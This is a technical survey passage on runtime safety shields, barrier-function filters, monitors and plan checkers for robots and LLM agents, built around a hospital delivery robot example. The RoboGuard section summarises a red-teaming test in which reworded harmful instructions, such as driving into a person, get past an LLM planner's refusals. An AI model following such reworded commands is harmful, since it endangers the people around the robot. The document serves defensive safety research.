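A saturated shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, and allowing any additional policy would break that guarantee. One saturated shield lets the robot continue on the left, and another lets it continue on the right. At least one saturated shield always exists, but the proof of this doesn't show how to compute one.

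Heck and colleagues use recorded runs to approximate a shield that keeps risk within a set limit. They begin with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one by one, adding each choice if even the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. They call the result an offline shield. An online shield starts without records and grows in the same way after each run.

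### The experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated tasks, including two drone deliveries, with three agents and three limits per task. The table gives the results for the reward-maximising agents on the drone tasks at a limit of 0.2. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted in 50-step runs.

| Shield | Small map: risk | Small map: allowed | Large map: risk | Large map: allowed |
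|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Classical | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| Local probabilistic | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| Online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.197 | 73.3% |
| Offline | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Offline, without memory | 0.054 | 23.9% | 0.000 | 16.0% |

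On the small map, the offline shield allowed three times as many actions as the classical one and reached the risk limit exactly, while the local shield changed nothing. On the large map, the local shield allowed more freedom than the offline one, with less risk. But nobody can rely on such a result in advance. On a power-management task, the local shield left the agent's risk at 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01.

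This local shield compares risks by subtraction. Jansen and colleagues' ratio test behaved like a classical shield in all four tasks, because any action with some risk fails the test when the safest action has none.

The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one, so its guarantee offered no benefit here. The offline shield lost most of its advantage on both drone maps when it had no record of earlier steps.

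The offline shields needed up to a million recorded steps, though most came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The online shield was the slowest, but it handled at least 700 queries a second, compared with the robot's 20 commands a second. All these risk figures depend on the model being correct.

### Updating a shield during a run

The online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time it appears and may permit it from the next run onwards. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield at every step can allow an unsafe policy, even if the software checks each time that the enlarged shield would be safe.

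Suppose the shield starts by permitting only waiting, and the robot comes out of the lift on the left and proposes to push on. A shield that permits this only on the left has a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the software accepts the update and lets the robot push on. If the robot had come out on the right, the software would have accepted an update permitting this only on the right, for the same reason. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but together they let the robot push on wherever it comes out, so a breach is certain.

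Waiting until the run ends to add permissions solves this because the software fixes each run's permissions before a side is chosen at random. If the robot proposes to continue on the left in its first run, the shield blocks it and adds the permission after the run. In later runs, the robot may continue on the left, but the shield always blocks it from continuing on the right.

### Predicting what the agent will probably do

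The shields above need a model of what each action might cause. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that learns from recordings of the agent instead. ProbGuard comes from a team that includes AgentSpec's developers, and it works in four steps:

1. Experts choose predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
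2. The software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. During operation, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state.
4. If that probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, it intervenes, for example by stopping the agent or adding a warning to the language model's prompt.

ProbGuard calculates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it behaves as usual, whereas a local shield calculates whether the agent could still stay safe if it behaved well from now on. This helps ProbGuard deal with accumulated risk. For a robot that habitually drives past all ten doorways, an accurate model would put the chance of a safe delivery at 98.02 per cent before the first doorway, so with a threshold of 99 per cent ProbGuard would intervene immediately. The forecast applies only to the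 recorded agent, so retraining the policy would require new recordings.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on seven simulated drives that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. At $\theta=0.3$, it gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100 per cent. The longest warnings are of little use because the alarm also sounds on safe drives.

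For a household agent built on a language model, the results were:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop at 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop at 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop at 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model at 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the model kept the agent far more useful than stopping it did. However, a threshold of 0.9 did not keep unsafe outcomes below 10 per cent, because the model can still choose a dangerous action after a warning.

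ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough recordings, its estimated probability lies within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. An error of 10 percentage points would be far too large for a hospital with a limit of 1 per cent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that this accuracy takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving tasks and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't cover the monitors they tested. It also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything relevant to the agent's next move, and it doesn't extend to whether an intervention will work.

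### Who sets the limit, and for how long

In all this research, the limit is a number that someone supplies. Its meaning depends on the period. A limit of 1 per cent per delivery sounds strict, but at 200 independent deliveries a day it allows two breaches a day on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\ \text{per cent}.$$

To keep the daily risk to 1 per cent, the hospital would need a limit of about 1 in 20,000 per delivery.

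The period must be finite, because a small risk that keeps recurring will almost certainly lead to a breach eventually. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the length of the mission, the battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. These are convenient for computation, but a patient who spends a month on the ward is exposed to many missions. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a guarantee for a short period into one for a longer period by adding up the risks, so the bound grows in proportion to time. The hospital can also start with the yearly risk it would accept and divide it among shorter periods.

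The hospital should also decide who may change the allowed risk later. Jansen and colleagues weaken their shield when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards. That is harmless in Pac-Man, but in a crowded corridor it would let the robot take more risk when people are in its way. If the hospital allows such adjustments, it needs a fixed upper bound on them.

Even a fixed limit on risk does not determine who bears it. In the lift example, a shield built from recorded runs reserves the whole allowance for whichever side comes first in the records, so visitors on that side bear all the risk. The hospital can influence this by choosing the order in which the software considers the recorded actions, or by removing some of them beforehand.

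## Continuous motion and safety filters

A shield can't list every permitted action for the delivery robot's motors, because they accept any acceleration within their limits. A safety filter instead looks for the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the policy's. If the policy's command would speed the robot up near a patient, the filter may hold the robot's speed steady or brake gently, depending on how much room is left.

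### A barrier function for the delivery robot

A control barrier function gives each state a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied such functions to cruise control and lane keeping.

Suppose the robot is driving straight towards a seated patient. Let $d$ be the distance left before the one-metre line, $v$ the robot's speed and $a$ its hardest braking. Stopping takes $v^2/(2a)$, so the room to spare is

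$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $d=1.5$ metres, $v=2$ metres per second and $a=2$ metres per second squared, $h$ is 0.5 metres.

Driving uses up distance at the rate $v$, while braking shortens the distance the robot needs to stop. If the robot brakes at $b$, the two effects add up to

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-v+\frac{v\,b}{a}=-2+b.$$

The filter requires $dh/dt\ge -h$, so the spare room $h$ may shrink no faster than its current size per second. Here that means $-2+b\ge -0.5$, so the braking $b$ must be at least 1.5 metres per second squared. The filter leaves a policy output of 1.8 unchanged, but replaces an output of 0, which would hold the speed constant, with 1.5.

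Under this condition, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)\,e^{-t}$, which never reaches zero. A command that satisfies the condition always exists, because full braking makes $dh/dt$ zero.

The designer can make the filter act earlier or later by requiring $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h$ with a different $\alpha$. At 2 metres per second, the least braking the filter accepts is:

| Distance left | $h$ | Least braking, $\alpha=1$ | Least braking, $\alpha=4$ |
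|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | None; may speed up |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m/s² | None; may speed up |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 1.25 m | 0.25 m | 1.75 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

The safe set is the same in both columns. The larger $\alpha$ gives the policy more freedom at first and makes the braking more sudden.

If the visitor walks towards the robot at speed $w$ while it brakes for $v/a$ seconds, the gap between them shrinks by another $wv/a$ metres, which the formula must subtract. At 1.4 metres per second this comes to 1.4 metres, so $h$ drops from 0.5 to −0.9. The robot is already outside the safe set, and the filter should have slowed it down sooner.

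### The problem a filter solves at each step

For a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ with several rules, each with its own barrier function $h_i$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h_i(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h_i(x)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's command and $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The left side of each condition is the rate at which $h_i$ would change under the command $u$. The conditions are linear in $u$ and the objective is a squared distance, so if the motor limits are also linear, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

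*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a humanoid robot whose walking policy was trained by reinforcement learning. A full cycle took about 0.35 milliseconds. On the real robot, joint-limit breaches fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Nearly all the improvement came from torque limits, which a simple cap on torque would also have enforced. Joint-speed breaches fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and rose to 1.32 with a second version of the filter. In simulated runs at high speed, the filter prevented every breach, but the robot still fell over after about three seconds because staying upright was not one of the rules.

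Finding $h$ is usually harder than solving the program. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that barrier functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and generally cover only part of the largest safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes that largest set on a grid, working backwards from the forbidden states much as a shield computation does. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each, the robot's position, heading and speed give 100 million grid points. Adding one visitor's position and velocity raises this to $10^{16}$.

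### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture needs no optimisation, because it only chooses between the policy's command and the fallback controller's. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the choice depends on whether the predicted next state is in the safe set. If the delivery robot holds 2 metres per second and the enforcer checks 20 times a second, Simplex passes the policy's commands through unchanged until about 1.1 metres remain, then brakes as hard as possible. The barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ starts braking when 3 metres remain. In a simple system simulated by Hobbs and colleagues, Simplex likewise switches from full acceleration to full deceleration, while an optimising filter intervenes gradually.

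Either kind of filter can define the safe set explicitly, with a formula, or implicitly, by simulating the fallback controller from the predicted state. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tested all four combinations on a simulated spacecraft that had to obey speed limits as it approached another. They averaged the computing time over 100 simulations:

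| Filter | Time relative to the fastest |
|---|---|
| Switching, with a formula | 1.00 |
| Optimising, with a formula | 3.25 |
| Switching, with a simulated fallback | 11.31 |
| Optimising, with a simulated fallback | 13.33 |

Simulating the fallback took much more computation than optimising did. The filter that switched on the basis of simulations also chattered, meaning that it kept alternating between the two controllers. This can happen at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback controller moves the system back inside and the main controller immediately moves it out again. Dunlap and colleagues also describe a latched fallback, which stays in control until a specified condition holds. On the delivery robot, this would stop the chattering but delay the parcel.

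### Planning an escape before accepting a command

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. It needs only a small set of states in which the robot can certainly remain safe, such as standing still outside the one-metre line. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the method, which works as follows:

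1. The filter receives the policy's command.
2. It searches for a sequence of commands that obeys every rule and ends in the small safe set. The first command must be as close as possible to the policy's.
3. It sends only that first command to the motors and repeats the search at the next step.
4. If a search fails, the rest of the previous plan is still available as an escape.

Unlike a fallback controller that only brakes, the filter can steer as part of its escape, but it has to plan many steps ahead within each control interval. Schoellig and colleagues point out that, for nonlinear motion, this optimisation problem is no longer a quadratic program and is harder to solve.

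Model-predictive shielding saves this effort by simulating one fixed fallback manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two other filters that depend on such a manoeuvre. One, a backup barrier function, adjusts each command so that the manoeuvre remains possible. The other, gatekeeper, looks for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch to the manoeuvre.

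In one test, a simulated robot had to pass through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept along it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. The results are averages over five trials:

| Filter | Policy's command unchanged | Goal reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
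| Model-predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. They check whether it could retreat now or one step from now, and partway down the hallway it can't, even if driving on to the goal would be safe. Gatekeeper searched up to ten seconds ahead and found a later chance to reach safety. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the same fallback and model, gatekeeper accepts the policy's command in every state where model-predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper's advantage nearly disappears if its search is too short or too coarse.

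### Guarantees and abruptness

All these designs keep the robot within the rules if the model is accurate, the starting state is safe and the filter always finds an answer in time. Depending on the design, the designer has to supply a valid barrier function, a fallback controller with a known safe region, or a final safe set and a sufficiently fast solver.

*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports that, over 100 simulated trials, a method with an ordinary barrier filter broke the safety rule eight times because its quadratic program had no solution. Three methods that predicted further ahead never broke the rule.

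Abrupt corrections can also prevent useful work. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested filters on a robot arm that, without a filter, lifted a bag and spilled it. A switching filter limited the lifting but barely let the arm move the bag. A learned barrier filter removed only the unsafe part of each command, so the arm slid the bag along the table. Predictive filters can be abrupt too, so *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) adds a penalty for rapid changes in the command. This makes the commands smoother but may move them further from those the policy proposed.

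### Weak brakes

The delivery robot's barrier function assumes that full braking is always available. On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. If it is moving at 2 metres per second with 1.5 metres left, the formula still gives a margin of half a metre, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

The fix is to assume the weakest braking the hospital can count on. The robot must then keep 2 metres free for stopping instead of 1, even on a dry floor, or slow to 1.4 metres per second. *BubbleCBF* (2026), a filter for robots navigating unknown surroundings, includes a bound that links motor strength to top speed and the filter's settings. A designer can use the bound to check whether given motors are strong enough or to choose settings that suit them. According to *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), simply adding motor limits to an existing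 barrier filter often works in practice but does not guarantee that the robot stays in the safe set.

### Rules with no common solution

There may be no command that satisfies every rule, even when each rule can be satisfied on its own. *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) proves this for a wheeled robot on the line between two obstacles. In a simplified version, the filter adds a margin for disturbances, so the rule for the obstacle in front requires the robot to reverse at 0.1 metres per second or more, while the rule for the obstacle behind requires it to drive forward at 0.1 metres per second or more. No speed satisfies both. The conflict also occurs at nearby positions, so it isn't a rare coincidence.

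The usual repair is a slack variable $\varepsilon\ge0$, which lets the filter relax a condition at a price $\lambda$:

$$\min_{u\in U,\ \varepsilon\ge0}\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2+\lambda\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h-\varepsilon.$$

Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in convex problems (which include these quadratic programs), a large enough linear penalty makes the filter use slack only when no command satisfies every condition. The program then always has a solution, but the solution may break a rule. *Pose-Parameterized Motion Planning and CBF-QP Self-Collision Filtering for a Long-Reach Drilling Boom* (2026) states explicitly that, for a drilling machine, any positive slack weakens the collision condition itself. With a separate penalty for each rule, the designer decides in advance which rule the filter relaxes when they conflict. The hospital would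 set a much higher penalty for approaching a patient than for scraping a wall.

A filter without slack needs another way to respond when its conditions conflict and no solution exists. Muraccioli and colleagues ran into such conflicts with their simulated humanoid on uneven ground. The infeasibility rate was about 5 per cent for one version of the filter and 11 per cent for the other. They tried two responses, which were to damp the joints until a solution existed again or to go back to the unfiltered policy with capped torques. Survival times were similar, but neither response guarantees that the robot obeys the rules while no solution exists.

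*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds to predictive filters a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states in which the original filter works, though the system may break a constraint on the way.

### Motion between two checks

The derivation of the barrier function also assumed that the filter corrects the command continuously, but the motors hold each command until the next one arrives. Suppose the filter uses $\alpha=4$ but checks only once a second. If the robot is 1.5 metres from the line and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, it satisfies the condition, so the filter lets it keep its speed. One second later, the robot is half a metre past the line.

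Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, demand more at each check, enough to cover the worst change that could occur before the next. This puts some safe states off limits. If the delivery robot can accelerate as hard as it brakes, one of their formulas can cost it up to $aT^2$ metres of room, where $T$ is the time between checks. At 20 checks a second, that is

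$$2\times0.05^2=0.005\ \text{metres},$$

or half a centimetre. At one check a second it is 2 metres.

The margin in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) also grows with the interval. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding commands is small enough. The hospital could use that result by drawing the line a little further from people. More frequent checks reduce the loss of space in every case, but they need a faster computer and faster sensors.

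### Delay

Checking more often doesn't help if each correction takes effect late. The filter can compensate by predicting the state in which its command will take effect. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at a steady 2 metres per second will have 1.3 metres left instead of 1.5, so $h$ is 0.3 and the minimum braking rises from 1.5 to 1.7 metres per second squared. The robot has to brake earlier and harder, and the quality of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If the delay varies, the designer has to allow for the longest one. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) handles delay and held commands together, and its fallback controller also updates only at fixed intervals.

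### Deadlines as barrier functions

A barrier function can measure spare time as well as spare distance. Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic with time limits and with conditions on measured quantities such as position. For example,

$$G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\textit{at a charger})$$

means that at every moment from 0 to 210, the agent must reach a charger within the following 90 time steps.

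Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce such rules while an agent learns, even if the chargers move unpredictably. For a single target, their barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take:

$$h=\tau-\frac{D+w\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the distance to the target and $w$ the target's top speed. The agent's top speed is $u_{\max}$, and disturbances can slow it by up to $d_{\max}$.

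Suppose the delivery robot has 90 seconds to reach a charging cart 40 metres away. The cart can move at 0.2 metres per second and the robot at 1, but disturbances can slow the robot by 0.1. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 58 metres at 0.9 metres per second, which takes about 64 seconds. That leaves about 26 seconds to spare, so it can keep delivering for now. As the spare time runs out, the filter turns it towards the cart. If there are several targets, the software first puts them in a feasible order, and the tightest deadline then determines the command.

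In simulation, the learner satisfied the charging rule in 99.56 per cent of cases during training. When it had to stay for a while at each of two additional moving targets, the figure was 95.2 per cent. Most failures were late arrivals, because the filter uses slack when the agent can't move fast enough. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$ time steps, where $\gamma$ is a setting of the filter and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of slack it ends up using, so the bound isn't known in advance. The agents also earned less reward than an unconstrained learner, because they had to keep leaving the area where they earned it.

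The method assumes an agent that can immediately move in any direction and has no momentum. A heavy delivery robot needs time to turn and brake, so its barrier function would have to account for that time. Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of such machines open.

### Filters on vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. An external filter can keep the robot away from obstacles without retraining the policy. AEGIS, which *VLSA* (2025) introduced, does this with a barrier function for the robot's hand. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends it to the wrist and forearm:

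1. At the start, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, and a detector finds it in the camera images.
2. The software fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the object.
3. Every five control steps, it updates the ellipsoid's position from the movement in the images.
4. A quadratic program adjusts each command to keep five ellipsoids on the robot arm clear of the object.

Agarwal compared this filter with AEGIS and with OSCBF, a filter that corrects the torques in the joints. The table shows averages over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving object:

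| Filter | Collisions | Tasks completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The test counts a collision when the object shifts by more than a millimetre, so some collisions are very light touches. If only episodes with recorded contact between robot and object count, the collision rate falls from 53.85 per cent without a filter to 13.17 per cent with Agarwal's. A real robot arm touched the object in 11 of 16 trials without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. The simulated objects moved at 5 centimetres per second, and a visitor walking at 1.4 metres per second is 28 times as fast.

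Better cameras would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the object moved farthest, the filter had a collision rate of 22.44 per cent, which fell to 18.43 per cent when it was given the object's exact shape and motion. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the object is stationary, the measurements are exact and the correction is continuous, and none of these holds here. The filter also predicts the movement of the arm's links only approximately and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. If the program has no solution, the filter sends the policy's original command to the arm, which removes the protection when the conditions are hardest to meet. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

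The filter takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of steps, while a typical call to the policy, which returns ten commands at once, takes 177.3 milliseconds. In other recent work, *VLPSA* (2026) aims to protect the robot's whole body, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates hazards using the policy's own attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image.

These policies have the same difficulty with refusals as the one that kept driving at the waiting-room door. Agarwal's policy doesn't observe the filter's corrections to the ten commands it has just issued, so it can't plan a way around the object until its next call. With stationary objects, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the object but failed its task rose from 1.5 per cent without a filter to 21.94 per cent when the filter guarded the hand, wrist and forearm. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections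 back to the policy. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead trains policies on more diverse demonstrations to prepare them for working with a safety filter.

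## Checking plans and supervising their execution

A filter on wheel commands can check only the next movement or the next few. A planner produces the whole route in advance, so an enforcer can check the steps in combination and reject a bad plan before the robot leaves the mail room.

Suppose the robot has one parcel for the isolation ward and one for ward 3. After visiting the isolation ward, it must disinfect before entering any other ward. The mail room is 4 minutes from either ward, the wards are 1 minute apart, and the disinfection station is 3 minutes from both wards and 2 from the mail room. The planner proposes going from the mail room to the isolation ward, then to ward 3, then to the disinfection station and back to the mail room, which takes 10 minutes. Each step is on the list of permitted actions, because robots may enter both wards at this hour. The plan still breaks the rule,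 because the robot enters ward 3 before disinfecting.

An enforcer that checks one step at a time, and remembers the visit to the isolation ward, stops the robot at the door of ward 3. The robot then has to drive to the disinfection station, return to ward 3 and go home, for a total of

$$4+1+3+3+4=15\ \text{minutes}.$$

An enforcer that reads the plan before execution can reject it immediately. The planner then puts ward 3 first, which satisfies the rule and still takes 10 minutes.

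Reading a plan before it runs also helps with rules about what must eventually happen, such as "a robot that collects a blood sample must later reach the laboratory". By Ray's theorem, an enforcer that checks one action at a time can't enforce this rule without disturbing some compliant runs. But a finished plan has a last step, so an enforcer can check the whole plan for a laboratory visit after the collection. Even if the plan includes the visit, the robot may still break down on the way.

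### Rules in planning languages

Many planners use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It describes a task by a set of facts, a goal, and actions with preconditions and effects. An ordinary goal concerns only the final state. According to *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017), the version for the 2006 planning competition added conditions on the entire sequence of states that a plan visits. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, work with five of them:

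| Constraint | What it requires | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Always($\phi$) | $\phi$ holds in every state | The robot is outside the waiting room |
| Sometime($\phi$) | $\phi$ holds in at least one state | The robot visits a charger |
| AtMostOnce($\phi$) | $\phi$ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | The robot enters the operating wing no more than once |
| SometimeBefore($\phi,\psi$) | If $\phi$ holds, $\psi$ held in an earlier state | A pharmacist checks a medicine before the robot hands it over |
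| SometimeAfter($\phi,\psi$) | If $\phi$ holds, $\psi$ holds then or later | The robot takes a sample to the laboratory after collecting it |

SometimeBefore is the wrong constraint for the disinfection rule, even though the rule resembles it. If the robot disinfected at the start of its round, that would satisfy the constraint for the rest of the plan, even after a visit to the isolation ward. As in the shield for this rule, the planner has to track "contaminated" as a separate fact. The constraint is then Always(not both contaminated and in another ward).

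A compiler can rewrite these constraints so that a planner without special support obeys them. For an Always constraint, it computes what must be true before each action for $\phi$ to be true afterwards, and adds this to the action's preconditions. For example, "Enter ward 3" gains the precondition "not contaminated". For SometimeBefore, the compiler adds a fact that records whether $\psi$ has held, and blocks any action that would make $\phi$ true before it has. For Sometime and SometimeAfter, it adds the requirement to the goal.

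Some earlier compilers first wrote out every action for every combination of objects. With 200 rooms, "carry a parcel from one room to another" alone has 39,800 versions. The compiler by Mantenoglou and colleagues skips this step and produces problems that are orders of magnitude smaller.

A robot arm's planner generates grasps, positions and paths during the search, so it can't list them all in advance. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, therefore give every plan a fact called "Valid". An action that breaks a rule deletes this fact, no action restores it, and the goal requires it. Once the fact is deleted, the planner's estimate of the distance to the goal becomes infinite, so it drops the branch before generating grasps and paths for it.

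In one example, a robot has to move two blocks between trays. The plan made without rules moved the blocks in the wrong order and carried them through a danger region, and adding the rules corrected both faults. Compiling each additional rule took about 30 to 80 milliseconds. A variant that put the rules into preconditions ran out of time in two of the three test environments and out of memory in the third. The rules can refer only to task-level facts, such as "the white block is in place", and not to the geometry of a path.

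### Pruning branches during the search

Some planners sample possible futures instead of searching through all of them. In Monte Carlo tree search, the planner repeatedly follows a promising branch of actions and chance events, plays out the rest at random, and uses the resulting reward to update its estimates. After a set number of rounds, it takes the first action with the best estimate and starts again from the new state.

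Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, add rules to this search in two places. Selection advice removes forbidden actions from the tree, and simulation advice restricts the random playouts to futures that obey the rule. For selection, a logic solver keeps action $a_0$ only if

$$\forall s_1\,\exists a_1\,\forall s_2\,\exists a_2\ldots\ \text{the path obeys the rule}.$$

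In words, for every possible next state $s_1$, the agent has an action $a_1$ that keeps it safe whichever state comes after that, and so on to the end of the lookahead. The computation resembles the one for a shield, but it covers only a few steps and runs during the search.

They prove that, under two conditions, pruning preserves the search's usual guarantee. The error in the estimated reward after $n$ rounds is then at most of the order of $(\ln n)/n$, and the chance of choosing a suboptimal action tends to zero as $n$ grows.

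The first condition is that the agent can always follow the selection advice, whatever random events occur. Otherwise, pruning can remove unlucky events as well as bad actions, and the planner then chooses actions as if those events could not happen. The delivery robot might plan to drive close to a lift because pruning had removed every future in which someone steps out.

The second condition is that the advice leaves at least one optimal strategy in the tree. This fails if the most rewarding route crosses the forbidden waiting room. Even then, the proof implies that the search converges to the best strategy that obeys the rule, which is what the hospital wants.

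They tested the method on a small Pac-Man maze with four randomly moving ghosts:

| Player | Games won out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search without advice | 17 |
| With selection advice | 25 |
| With simulation advice | 71 |
| With both | 85 |
| Human players | 44 |

Simulation advice forbids no moves but helped most, probably because random playouts are full of avoidable collisions that make good positions look hopeless. The selection advice checked only three steps ahead, and when it found no safe action, the search continued without pruning, so the losses in the remaining 15 games are unsurprising.

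Each move took roughly ten minutes with both kinds of advice. A reduced version took 5 seconds per move and won 76 per cent of games. A robot could wait that long only when choosing a route.

### RoboGuard's check of finished plans

Pruning requires access to the planner's search. If a language model writes the plan, the enforcer usually has to wait for the result and accept or reject it. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which does this in four steps:

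1. A designer writes general rules in plain language, such as "do not harm others".
2. A second language model reads the robot's current map and turns the rules into temporal logic. If the map shows a construction area, one result might be $G(\neg\textit{go to construction area})$.
3. Software translates the proposed plan into a sequence of actions and runs it through an automaton built from the formula.
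4. If the automaton accepts the sequence, the plan goes ahead. If not, RoboGuard returns the safety specification in its place.

The second language model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user has no direct way to talk it out of a rule.

The main tests of RoboGuard used 70 harmful instructions, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, in three types of simulated environment. An attack program reworded the instructions to get past the planner's own refusals. Unsafe plans went ahead in 92.3 per cent of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it.

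The planner completed every safe task in both conditions. But there were only ten, and most were simple requests such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant, so the result is little evidence of how often RoboGuard would block legitimate work in a crowded hospital.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always returns a safe result, meaning one that satisfies the generated formula. The translation from plain language has no such guarantee and caused the failures. In some tests, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Removing step-by-step reasoning from the translation raised the success rate of attacks in an office building from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

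### Rules learned from failed runs

RoboGuard needs people to state the rules first, whereas *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from an agent's past runs. A language model compares failed runs with successful ones and fills in one of six templates, such as "do A once before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing". A fixed compiler then turns the template into a guard that blocks actions.

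Before using a guard, the software replays it over recorded runs. The guard must block at least one action in at least 30 per cent of the failed runs, but no more than 15 per cent of the actions that had an effect and no more than 10 per cent of the actions in successful runs. The successful runs are essential. When an early trial gave the model only failed runs, the rule it proposed wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of successful runs.

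One test environment was ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory in which the agent acts through text. An agent that selects the object to be measured before the thermometer can end the run immediately. Another was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of runs with at least one breach:

| Environment | No added rule | Rule written in the prompt | Rule enforced by a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
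| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

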